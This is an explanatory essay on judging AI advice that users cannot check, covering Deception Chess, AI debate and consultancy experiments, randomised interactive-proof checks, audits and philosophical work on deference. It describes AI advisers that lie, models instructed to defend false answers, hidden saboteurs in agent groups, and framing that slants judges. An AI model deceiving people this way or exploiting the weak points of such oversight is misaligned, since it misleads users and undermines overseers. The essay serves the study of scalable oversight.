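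Quizzes also prevent most of the checking a careful user would do. Jones and colleagues told participants not to look anything up, and excluded those who admitted doing so. The family with the damp wall can test it with foil, ask a neighbour or wait a week. In these experiments people mostly had to judge an answer by how it sounded and what they already knew, so the results apply best to advice that users cannot or do not check.

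In another way, the quizzes were too easy, because the participants who learned to avoid a bad adviser were told the right answer within minutes, four times in a row, by a source they had no reason to doubt. A family that turns down the contractor may wait all winter to learn whether the wall was drying out, and someone who asks whether to leave a job never finds out what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

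## Does it help to hear several advisers who disagree?

A family that can't check an answer about their damp wall can ask a second adviser. If the two disagree, the family knows at least one is wrong, and each adviser may expose mistakes in the other's case. This could make bad advice easier to spot than in the experiments with a single adviser, where people accepted most wrong answers.

### Two games of Deception Chess

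In 2023 Yudkowsky suggested testing whether weak chess players benefit from expert advice when two of their three experts are lying. A LessWrong user called Zane organised two such games. In each, a weaker player faced a computer and discussed the moves in an online chat with three stronger players, one of whom was honest and two of whom wanted the player to lose.

*Deception Chess* describes the first game, which the weaker player, Alex, won. Alex's rating was about 800–900 on the US Chess Federation's scale, and the advisers' were about 1500–1600. Zane estimated the computer's at 1200–1300. By the standard formula, someone rated D points below an opponent scores on average

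1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)),

which is about 9% for a gap of 400 points. Alex's win is therefore some evidence that the advice helped. But when the game ended, Alex put 70% on the wrong adviser being the honest one.

Alex concentrated on judging moves instead of working out who was lying. He found it much easier to compare a suggested move with the alternatives than to think of a good move himself. He also avoided risky positions, even when the advisers strongly recommended them, and treated agreement among all three as a strong signal.

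The adviser Alex trusted most, a user called aphyer, had planned to give good advice for most of the game and betray him late, but the computer blundered too soon for that to work. One of aphyer's lies helped Alex. Aphyer thought a certain queen move was the best available, so he made up a risk that the computer might trap the queen. Alex believed him and played something else, and computer analysis later showed that the risk was real.

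Honest advice could also look suspicious. Near the end, Zane, the honest adviser, recommended giving up a pawn to reach a simpler position he thought was winning, and Alex refused. Zane later wondered whether an honest adviser should sometimes keep quiet about a good move that looks like a trick, but thought this would be risky.

In the second game, the player, Max, was a beginner, and the advisers were rated about 1900 on Chess.com. The computer's official rating there was 1400, which Zane considered somewhat inflated. On move 22, Blake, a deceptive adviser, urged Max to capture a rook. The honest adviser, Conor, insisted that this was a horrible blunder. Max was running out of time and took the rook at once. The computer captured his queen on the next move and soon won.

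Afterwards, Max was sure that Blake had been lying. He had not realised there were two liars, but once Zane told him, he correctly named the other with 90% confidence. Max lost even though he identified both liars, perhaps too late to help, whereas Alex had trusted a liar and won.

Zane blamed the loss mainly on the lack of time. The larger skill gap also made honest advice harder to defend. The advisers could rarely discuss more than a move or two ahead with Max, so they argued about general principles, which a liar can cite as easily as an honest adviser. Max also misunderstood chess notation and at least once played a different move from the one suggested. Zane thought this made the game a poorer test. A commenter disagreed, arguing that people advised by a much more capable AI system will also be confused and short of time, and that honest advisers have to be able to help them anyway.

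Zane never organised a third game. One win in two games is compatible with any underlying chance of winning from about 1% to 99%. Neither player played comparison games without advice.

In 2020, Miller and colleagues had proposed getting far more data by using machine learning to train four chess programs: a player, an opponent, a friendly adviser and a hostile one. The player would be given the odds of getting each adviser but not told which one it had. After millions of games, researchers could find the minimum chance of a friendly adviser at which the player stopped ignoring the advice. A minimum of 40% would be worse news than one of 20%. People could then take the player's place. In one version, the two advisers would debate their recommendations in front of the player.

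### Why an opponent might expose a lie

In a debate, two advisers argue for opposing answers before a judge. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Each adviser earns a reward for convincing the judge, so each gains by exposing the other's errors. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

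Suppose an adviser claims that 1,024 receipts add up to $50,000, and the true total is lower. The opponent disputes this, and the adviser has to give a separate total for each half of the pile. If the two totals add up to $50,000, at least one of them is too high, and the opponent says which. The adviser then has to split that half again. After ten rounds they are arguing about one receipt, which the judge can read. The judge has checked ten small additions and one receipt instead of adding up the whole pile.

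In a consultancy, one adviser argues for one answer and the user asks questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people ordinarily use a question-answering system this way. The user has to find the weak point without help. If only one of the 1,024 receipts is wrong, a user who picks one at random has less than a 0.1% chance of finding it. In earlier experiments with human consultants, the consultant caused many of the judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence.

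Debate works only if the opposing adviser can find the error and the judge can recognise it. Two chess challenges in Richard Willis's *AI debate*, posted soon after the first Deception Chess game, show how each condition can fail. In one, readers saw a written debate between an honest and a deceptive adviser who recommended different moves. All three readers who chose between those moves picked the deceptive adviser's. The moves were close in strength, so this was not a serious mistake. But one reader could not verify any sequence longer than about three moves, and the strongest of the three dismissed the honest adviser's main rebuttal as nonsense.

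In the other challenge, the advisers answered the player's questions but never replied to each other, which made it more like two consultancies than a debate. One player questioned both at length and bluffed about planning to ignore them. The player ended up 75% confident in the deceptive adviser and chose a blunder. The case for that move depended on a claim that the opponent could not safely capture a certain pawn, and the player never asked the honest adviser about that claim. In a debate, the honest adviser could have raised it without being asked.

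### What happened when people judged debates

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues collected 507 human judgements in five experiments. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject. For example, they decided whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them and then lost interest. About half of the participants began with a mistaken belief about the wider subject, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

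Participants gave an answer and a confidence rating, then either read a debate or questioned a consultant, and answered again. The model Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the consultant. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers assigned each debater a statement to defend, so one debater always had to defend the false one. They could assign the consultant either statement.

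Two of the groups that read debates later discussed the question with others, but they gave their own answers first. The table shows each group's accuracy before and after the debate or consultancy, excluding any later discussion.

| | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
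| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |

The main result of Carro and colleagues is that the share of right answers in the debate-only group rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen people changed from a wrong answer to a right one, and four changed from right to wrong. Chance alone would rarely produce such an imbalance, but the 95% range for the gain is wide, from about 7 to 26 percentage points. The final 57.6% also has a margin of about 10 points either way, so this group's result alone does not show that people who read a debate do better than a coin toss.

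The other two groups read debates in the same way and gained less. Across all 324 people in the three groups, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of about 10 points, with a range of roughly 5 to 16. This overall gain is probably a better guide to how much debate helped than the 16-point gain in one group.

The experiment is weaker evidence that debate beats consultancy. After the session, the debate-only group was about 9 points more accurate than the consultancy group, but the margin of error is about 15 points. The debate-only group also started 10 points lower, which left it more room to improve, and earned more on average (£16.93 an hour compared with £11.48). Consultancy also did worse here than it would with a system that tries to answer correctly, because a consultant could be assigned the false statement.

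Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, and debate raised it from 58 to 68. In the consultancy group, 18 people gave up a right answer and 16 gave up a wrong one, so the consultant seems to have been about as persuasive when defending a wrong answer as when defending a right one.

People's confidence after reading a debate was some guide to whether they were right. Those who rated their confidence at 85 or more were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone in the analysis. But only 28% of the judgements were that confident, and even those were not accurate enough for the water company to act on, because it needs to be 98% sure.

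### Juries and voting

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. They formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate, and counted the votes those people would have cast. The groups never met, so their members didn't influence each other. A simple majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, and the second was the highest accuracy of any human set-up in the study.

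Weighting by confidence produced the right verdict in 47 of 72 groups (65.3%, with a margin of error of about 11 points), compared with 45 for a simple majority. That difference is too small to show that weighting works better.

The benefit of voting itself is easier to explain. If three judges are each right with probability p, and their errors are independent, a majority of them is right with probability

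p²(3 − 2p).

For p = 0.586, the accuracy of all 324 people after reading a debate, this gives 62.8%, almost exactly what the simple majorities achieved. When most people are wrong, voting makes the result worse. If each judge is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35% of the time. A jury therefore doesn't protect against a common misconception unless the debate first corrects it in enough jurors. In the debate-only group, accuracy rose from 20% to 44% among people who started with a mistaken belief about the wider subject, so a majority of such people would still usually be wrong.

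Discussing the debate in small groups for three to ten minutes did not improve accuracy for one set of participants. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

### Mixed results, and when a critic helps

Earlier experiments had mixed results. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about long texts. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, and in 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found a similar benefit with AI judges. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that AI judges who could see everything did not consistently do better by reading a debate than by answering directly. Debate may therefore help most when the debaters can supply facts that the judge lacks.

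This could explain why the AI judges in the experiments by Carro and colleagues benefited less than the people did, since the models probably knew many of the facts already. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps an AI judge. The tasks were programming problems and visual logic puzzles whose answers a computer can check. No model was assigned an answer to defend. One model proposed a solution and argued for it, a critic said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The consultancy version had no critic.

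The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no clear difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to the judge's performance on right and wrong solutions. In the three pairings that improved, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected about as many right solutions as before.

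Elasky and colleagues concluded that the critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and that the judge must check the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. In one unsuccessful pairing, the judge worked through the problem for itself in 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy but only 31% under debate. Both conditions were met in all three successful pairings and neither was met in the other two, so the experiment cannot show how much each one matters.

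Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument hardly changed the verdicts. On the programming problems, a second consultant arguing for its own solution did not provide the same benefit as a critic. If this also holds for people, a user doesn't need to set up a full debate. The family with the damp wall could give another system the answer "it is condensation" and ask for the most serious objection to it. If the objection is that rain is coming through the wall, they can look behind the foil. They would gain little by asking the second system for another explanation of the damp.

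*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has the advisers work together, instead of competing, to reduce their disagreement to a simpler point that a weaker judge can verify. This may suit systems that make honest mistakes, but a deceptive adviser has little incentive to help find the point that would expose it.

In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues studied four kinds of oversight game, including debate. Overseers succeeded less often as the system they oversaw grew stronger relative to them.

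### Advisers that make the same mistakes

Suppose three advisers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. If all three agree, the chance that they are right is 0.9³/(0.9³ + 0.1³), or 99.9%. If the advisers are instead copies of one system that always give the same answer, the chance is still 90%. The water company could act in the first case but not in the second, although it would see the same three answers.

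*Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026) describes groups of AI agents that chose chess moves together. In some versions of the experiment, a few agents were secretly trying to make the group lose. In two versions, the groups played 17 moves of the worst kind. A majority of the honest agents had already recommended 16 of these, and ten of those recommendations were unanimous. Similar agreement nearly harmed Alex in the first Deception Chess game. All three advisers apparently thought the bad queen move was good, and he avoided it only because one of them lied.

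Discussion can make shared errors worse. Carro and colleagues formed panels of seven AI judges and instructed some to start from a true belief about the subject and others from a false one. When every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time but a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges in the mixed panels were also told to play people of different backgrounds, so the variety of models may not fully explain the difference.

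Debate has the same problem, because an opponent cannot expose an error that it shares. Two copies of a model, like the debaters in these experiments, probably share many errors. Using systems from different developers should help, though they may have learned the same mistake from the same books and websites. If the systems might be misleading people on purpose, the opponent must also gain more from exposing a lie than from going along with it. Users may find this hard to establish when one company runs both systems.

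Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, add that even when a debate produces the correct verdict, the advisers can slant what the judge believes about other matters by choosing which true facts to present and how to frame them.

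## How can a few checks justify accepting an answer?

Debate depends on a second adviser that can find a mistake and has a reason to expose it. A user without one can question a single system instead, as long as each question has a known chance of revealing a mistake. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Baotong Zhang, Dean Foster and João Sedoc work out how many of these checks an answer should pass before the user accepts it.

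### Checking a conference schedule

Their main example is a conference organiser who gets a schedule from a language model. The model claims that the schedule has no conflicts, meaning that every session fits the times when its speakers and room are free, and no speaker or room has two sessions at once. The organiser reviews the claim like this:

1. Before questioning the system, list every requirement that the schedule must meet. The schedule and the records of who is free stay fixed from then on.
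2. In each round, draw one requirement at random from the whole list, including those already checked, and ask the system for the entries that show the schedule meets it.
3. Compare those entries with the original records. The check passes only if the entries are accurate and the schedule meets the requirement.
4. Reject the schedule as soon as a check fails. Accept it once enough checks have passed. If the organiser runs out of rounds first, reject it.

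Suppose the system's timetable has Lee giving a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sitting on a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. If the organiser draws the requirement that these two sessions don't overlap as one to check, the check fails no matter how the system explains the timetable.

Rejecting a schedule means only that the review did not justify accepting it. The schedule may still be correct, because the system may have cited the wrong entry or the organiser may have misread a time.

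### How many passes are enough?

Let q be the highest chance that a false answer passes a check the person carries out correctly. With J requirements on the list, a schedule that has a conflict breaks at least one of them, and a random draw picks that one with probability at least 1/J. So q is 1 − 1/J. Let c be the lowest chance that the person carries out a check correctly, whatever the system has replied. A false answer fails a check with probability at least c(1 − q), so it passes with probability at most

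1 − c(1 − q).

This combined bound assumes the worst about human slips, namely that every botched check lets the false answer through.

The organiser keeps a running score of the evidence, starting at 1. Each passed check raises the score by dividing it by the combined bound, and a failed check sets it to zero. The organiser accepts the schedule when the score reaches 1/d, where d is the chance of false acceptance they will tolerate. If they tolerate a 5% chance, the score must reach 20.

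For a small conference with ten requirements and an organiser who carries out 95% of checks correctly, the combined bound is 1 − 0.95 × 0.1, or 0.905. Each pass multiplies the score by about 1.1, so the score reaches 20 after 31 passes in a row.

The organiser may reject a correct schedule if the system gives an inadequate reply or the organiser checks a reply incorrectly. Suppose the system replies adequately 99% of the time and the organiser checks correctly 95% of the time. The chance that both happen in all 31 rounds is (0.99 × 0.95)³¹, or about 15%. This is the guaranteed minimum chance of accepting a correct schedule. The real chance is higher if some mistakes don't change the result of a check, but the organiser can't count on that.

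Random draws are a poor choice for a list this short. If the organiser checks each of the ten requirements once, a schedule with a conflict gets through only if they make a mistake on the check that would have exposed it, which happens at most 5% of the time. A correct schedule has at least a 54% chance of passing all ten checks.

Random checks work much better when each one covers more of the answer. Suppose a restaurant chain has 20 kitchens that each order the same 20 ingredients, and 20 suppliers have quoted prices for them. A system fills in a table of 400 totals, showing what each kitchen's order would cost from each supplier. To check the table, the manager tosses a coin for each supplier, then adds up the prices for each ingredient from the suppliers that came up heads. The cost of each kitchen's order at these combined prices should equal the sum of its totals for the same suppliers.

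If any of the 400 totals is wrong, this comparison reveals it at least half the time. However the other coins land, including the supplier with the wrong total changes the result by the size of the error, so the comparison can't balance both with that supplier and without it. Rusins Freivalds published the method in 1977 for checking products of matrices, which are grids of numbers like these.

| | Schedule with ten requirements | Table of 400 totals |
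|---|---|---|
| Chance that a false answer passes a correct check (q), at most | 90% | 50% |
| Combined bound, with c = 95% | 90.5% | 52.5% |
| Passes needed, with d = 5% | 31 | 5 |
| Chance of accepting a true answer, at least | 15% | 74% |

Requiring more passed checks lowers the risk of accepting a wrong table, but it also lowers the guaranteed chance of accepting a correct one. A manager who will tolerate at most 5% false acceptances and 30% false refusals has to require exactly five passes. With four, the manager might accept a wrong table up to 7.6% of the time, and with six, the guaranteed chance of accepting a correct table falls to 69%, just below the 70% needed. For the ten-requirement schedule, no number of random checks meets both limits.

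The manager could also recalculate every total. Zhang and colleagues compare the two methods for grids of this size, using assumed figures for how reliably a person works. Five checks keep false acceptances to 3.3%, while recalculating everything allows up to 6.2%, because a person is more likely to make a mistake in one long task. But if they assume that recalculating is half as demanding, its false acceptances fall to 3.4%, which also meets the 5% limit. So whether splitting up a review helps depends on how much easier the small checks are, which nobody has measured.

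### Why the system's strategy doesn't matter

The guarantee against false acceptance holds even if the system lies, flatters the organiser or changes its approach after every question. *Efficient Weighting Schemes for Auditing Instant-Runoff Voting Elections* (2024) explains the mathematics with a gambler who starts with $1, cannot go into debt and plays only fair or unfavourable games. The gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. If the chance were higher, the gambler could stop at $20 and end up with more than $1 on average, which is impossible in such games. This is Ville's inequality, and *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) surveys the many statistical tests based on it.

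The organiser's score behaves like the gambler's money. If the schedule has a conflict, each check passes at most 90.5% of the time. A pass divides the score by 0.905 and a failure sets it to zero, so on average the score never grows. It therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The system can't improve these odds through its wording, because it can't remove the conflict from a fixed schedule or influence which requirement the organiser draws. It could make its replies confusing, so c has to hold for the most confusing reply possible.

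The 5% is the chance of accepting a false answer. The chance that an accepted answer is false also depends on how likely the answer was to be right at the start. Acceptance multiplies the odds of being correct by at least 3.3 for the schedule in the ten-requirement example, and by at least 18 for the table of totals. A user who began with even odds would end up at least 77% sure of the schedule and at least 95% sure of the table. The user could then compare each figure with their threshold for acting.

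The guarantee also covers only one review of one answer. If the organiser rejects a schedule and the system sends another faulty one, the new schedule has its own 5% chance of being accepted. After 14 faulty schedules, the chance that the organiser has accepted one could be as high as 51%.

### Random draws and follow-up questions

If an organiser always started with the keynotes and worked down the list until time ran out, a deceptive system could hide a conflict in the last session of the day, though the organiser might still find plenty of honest mistakes. Letting the system suggest what to check would be worse. A random draw gives every requirement the same chance of being checked, and the system has to commit to the schedule before the organiser draws one.

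Drawing new checks each round also justifies multiplying the evidence from one round to the next. The family with the damp wall could repeat their foil test ten times, but if the first test missed a leak because the week was dry, the next nine might miss it for the same reason, and the tenth pass would then add almost no evidence.

An organiser who notices something odd about Lee's sessions will want to ask about them, which strict random checking doesn't allow. Zhang and colleagues allow it by mixing random questions with ones the organiser chooses. In each round, the organiser draws a question at random with a probability fixed beforehand, and otherwise asks whatever seems most useful. The two kinds of question must be indistinguishable to the system. If half the rounds are random, the ten-requirement schedule needs 62 passes instead of 31. The organiser's own questions may find a conflict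 sooner, and any failed check still leads to rejection. Passing them adds no extra evidence, because nobody knows how likely they were to expose a conflict. Questions that only ask for clarification provide no evidence at all, though they use up a round.

Long lists of requirements take too many checks to be practical. A ten-session conference can have 100 requirements: one for each session's availability, and two for each of the 45 pairs of sessions. If the organiser checks correctly 90% of the time, they need 332 passes to accept a schedule when every question is random, and 1,663 when one in five questions is random. An organiser with time for only 20 rounds would reject every schedule, including the correct ones.

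### Can people carry out the checks?

Everything above assumes a value for c, which Zhang and colleagues have not measured. They also warn that the guarantee needs a success rate that holds in every round, even after a misleading reply, so an average is not enough.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge 15 AI answers about three news articles, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group checked them against the full article, another against three passages picked out by a search program, and a third against an AI explanation of the answer. The groups judged 86%, 83% and 81% of the answers correctly, and the differences could be due to chance.

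However, people who read AI explanations accepted many more answers of every kind. The published averages imply that they accepted roughly 60% of the wrong ones, compared with 26% for people who had the full article and 19% for those who had the passages. This supports the organiser's rule of comparing entries with the original records. The participants were members of the public with little at stake, so a careful organiser comparing one time with another would probably do better. But even the participants who had the full article fell well short of the 95% in the examples.

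Zhang and colleagues ran simulations without human participants. One language model answered multiple-choice questions and defended its answers. Another played the user and could accept an answer, reject it or challenge its weakest point. Most of the runs come from *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), which used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a broader and harder test. The table shows how often the second model accepted the first model's initial answer unchanged.

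| Answering model and checking model | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Acceptance multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 | 101 of 151 | 4.5 |
| GPQA: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 | 83 of 153 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 | 24 of 96 | 0.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 | 158 of 215 | 2.0 |

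Claude Haiku's approval was useful evidence on the science questions but not on the harder test, where it accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. A third pair on GPQA gave only eight wrong answers, too few to judge. Zhang and colleagues also told Claude Sonnet to defend wrong answers to the GPQA questions. Claude Haiku accepted 12 of these 198 answers, and 18 of 198 when Sonnet was also told that it was arguing with a smaller model, a difference that could be due to chance.

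These results don't give an estimate of c for people. They also don't test the guarantee, because the checking model chose its own questions, drew nothing at random and kept no score. It judged whether an argument was sound, which seems to work only when the judge knows the subject.

### Splitting an argument into steps

People can divide an argument into small pieces even though it doesn't come with a list of requirements. The research organisation Ought (2020) tested this in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims, and supported each of those with short quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Judges who had not read the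 review saw one step each and rated how likely it was to hold. At least four judges rated each step, and a claim counted as true only if they accepted all its steps.

The method accepted a claim if the judges' combined rating was high enough. Ought chose how to combine the ratings and where to set the threshold after seeing the data. Judges who saw a claim without any argument could only guess. When judges saw the arguments, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and only one of 25 false ones under the best settings, so acceptance multiplied the odds that a claim was true by about 10. Under other reasonable settings, it accepted 12 of the true claims and nine of the false ones, so acceptance multiplied the odds by only 1.4.

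The judges disagreed widely about the same steps, and they often overlooked missing evidence. One false claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The supporting steps showed that the reviewer was glad the film had spread, but the reason was its artistic treatment of history. The second expert could use only quotations, so they had no way to point out this gap. True claims failed for the opposite reason, because a review might make a film sound good over two paragraphs without any single sentence showing it.

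The organiser's checks avoid these problems because each has a definite result and the list covers everything the claim requires. In the film arguments, people had to judge whether each step held, and nobody could say how likely an argument for a false claim was to contain a step that looked wrong.

Whether a few checks can be enough also depends on how much small errors affect the result. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, study long computations that rely on many human judgements or looked-up facts. They prove that a person can verify such a computation by checking a small sample of those judgements or facts, if the result stays the same when a small share of them are wrong. Earlier work by other researchers shows that no general shortcut exists when the result depends on every one being right.

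Suppose a system sorts 10,000 customer complaints, puts 70% of them in the delivery group, and reports that most are about delivery. For the report to be false, at least 20% of the complaints must be in the wrong group. If a manager reads 14 complaints drawn at random and finds them all in the right group, a false report had at most a 4.4% chance of passing (0.8¹⁴). The same 14 checks would be enough for a million complaints. A few checks are not enough for the conference schedule, because a single clash among 100 requirements makes the claim false. Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest making results more robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer.

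### Which advice can a user check this way?

The method suits claims that are definitely true or false, that break down into a complete list of requirements, and that people can compare with records the system cannot alter. An accountant could use it to check that every expense in a tax return has a matching receipt, and an editor to check that every quotation in a report appears in its source. If a machine can check the whole claim exactly, as with a formal proof, sampling is unnecessary.

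This kind of checking doesn't work for forecasts, because the records that would settle them don't exist yet, or for business strategies, because nobody can list everything that has to be true for one to succeed. Questions of value, such as whether to move abroad to be near family, have no record to compare the answer with. The family with the damp wall can't list requirements that together would rule out every cause except condensation, so passing several tests gives them no guarantee of this kind.

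Much advice combines claims that can be checked against records with judgments that those records can't settle. If a system advises a company to buy a competitor, the company can check the competitor's sales figures against the competitor's accounts. A match supports the figures but doesn't show that the purchase is wise. The records may also be wrong. If a speaker gave an event organiser the wrong arrival date, a schedule can meet all the organiser's listed requirements and still put the talk at a time when the speaker is absent.

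### Auditing a system's record

When people can't check an answer in this way, they may look at how often the system has been right before. In a random audit, someone draws a sample of past answers and investigates each one thoroughly. If all N turn out correct, the error rate is, with 95% confidence, below

1 − 0.05^(1/N),

a standard formula that *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies to software for detecting AI-written text. For 1,000 correct answers this gives about 0.3%. If the error rate were higher than that, a sample of 1,000 would contain at least one error more than 95% of the time. Getting the limit below 0.1% takes 2,995 correct answers. The auditor must fix the size of the sample beforehand and draw the answers independently, so 1,000 answers to near-identical questions would not do.

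An audit counts only the errors that the auditor notices. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI-written medical notes, cites a comparison in which clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. If auditors notice only a quarter of all errors, finding none in 1,000 answers puts the upper limit on the error rate at 1.2% instead of 0.3%.

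An overall error rate can also hide categories in which a system does much worse. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) examined a system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as their housing, from medical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. The auditing method learned to sample the weak categories more often, which reveals problems with fewer checks than sampling evenly.

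The organiser's 5% limit applies to any faulty schedule, including one designed to deceive. An audit only limits the average error rate among answers like those sampled. That is enough when no single answer matters much. Christiano calls such situations low-stakes in *Low-stakes alignment*, and argues that developers can then correct a system by retraining it on its mistakes before they add up to serious harm. He adds that things could still get worse through thousands of small changes that people don't understand.

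Rare failures can matter a great deal when a system answers enough questions. A fault that appears once in a million answers would almost certainly be absent from an audit of 1,000, but it would appear about 1,000 times in a billion answers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to predict such failures by measuring how likely each test question is to produce one. The forecasts worked for up to about 1,000 times the number of questions tested.

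The water company's threshold of 98% allows an error rate of up to about 2%, so a clean audit of 1,000 proposals would be more than enough. If a harmful proposal could poison the supply and cost $50 million instead of $500,000, the company would need an error rate below 0.02%, which would require a clean audit of about 15,000 proposals. Even then, the system might behave differently after the audit.

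## When is it reasonable to follow an answer one cannot check?

A patient who asks a question-answering system whether to have an operation can't break the answer into small parts to check, and may not know of any audit of similar answers. The patient can still defer to the system, which means adopting its answer because of who gave it, without judging its content. People often defer to doctors and mechanics, and philosophers debated when this is reasonable long before AI systems existed.

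### The novice and the expert

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a person can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who hears two supposed experts disagree. The novice has no opinions on the subject that they can rely on, and no time to become an expert. The philosopher John Hardwig had written that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman disagrees, because a novice can have good reason to think that an expert's reasons are good without knowing what they are. He lists five kinds of evidence:

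- the arguments each expert gives for their own view and against the other's
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- appraisals by third parties, including degrees and licences
- each expert's interests and biases
- each expert's track record

*The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026) points out that people face the same problem when they choose which AI systems to rely on. However, some of this evidence is weaker for AI systems.

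### Arguments and agreement

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a novice cannot tell whether it is true. Experts' arguments consist largely of esoteric statements, so a novice usually has to judge the arguments indirectly. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes, and the other rebuts none, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor sign of knowledge, because well-coached witnesses give them too.

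Fluent replies to objections are an even poorer sign of expertise in a language model than in a person, because a model can answer almost any objection fluently in seconds. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a study of how people judge financial advice from AI, recommends that systems let users inspect the sources of advice separately from the advice itself, so that users don't mistake a professional style for expertise. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* (2026) predicts that AI will become far more persuasive than any human within our lifetimes. If that happens, an AI's winning an argument against a person will be little evidence that the AI is right.

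Agreement means less when advisers share their mistakes, and Goldman shows how to calculate how much less. Suppose the family with the damp wall thinks there is an even chance that the cause is condensation. They consult an adviser who says "condensation" 80% of the time when that is the cause and 20% of the time when it isn't. Hearing this answer multiplies the odds by four. If a second adviser agrees, Goldman's analysis multiplies them again by

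P(second agrees | first says condensation, and it is) / P(second agrees | first says condensation, and it isn't).

When a second adviser agrees with the first, the odds that the first is right are multiplied by a ratio. This ratio is the share of the first adviser's right answers that the second confirms, divided by the share of wrong answers that the second confirms. If the second adviser confirms 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, the ratio is 1.5, and odds of 4 to 1 rise to 6 to 1. For a guru's disciple, who always agrees with the guru, the ratio is 1, so the disciple's opinion adds nothing. The ratio is also 1 for someone who repeats the first adviser only 40% of the time, if they are just as likely to repeat a mistake as a right answer.

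In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that this kind of agreement can sometimes add evidence, and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. If followers chose their leader carefully, for example, their number may be evidence that the leader is reliable. A chatbot's popularity might likewise be weak evidence of its reliability if many people kept using it because its answers worked out. Agreement among a thousand copies of the chatbot doesn't add evidence in this way, because the copies didn't choose the chatbot.

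### Appraisals and interests

A medical licence is good evidence about a doctor partly because people who pass medical exams have usually learned a great deal that the exams don't test. An AI model can pass the same exams without the abilities they leave untested, so its score is weaker evidence of how it will handle a real patient.

Independent evaluations of AI are also rare. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that companies cannot credibly grade their own systems and that regulators rarely have the expertise to design good tests. It proposes turning experts' reasoning into written standards that AI judges apply automatically. In a first trial on AI news reporting, these judges matched the experts' consensus on the quality of sources and the neutrality of answers. Users would have to trust the AI judges too, but experts could check a sample of the verdicts.

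Goldman uses a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs to illustrate how a source's interests can be evidence of its reliability. Of the studies funded by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may prefer to fund studies of their more promising drugs. Either way, a reader learns little from a company-funded study with a favourable or neutral conclusion, because 95% of company-funded studies reached one.

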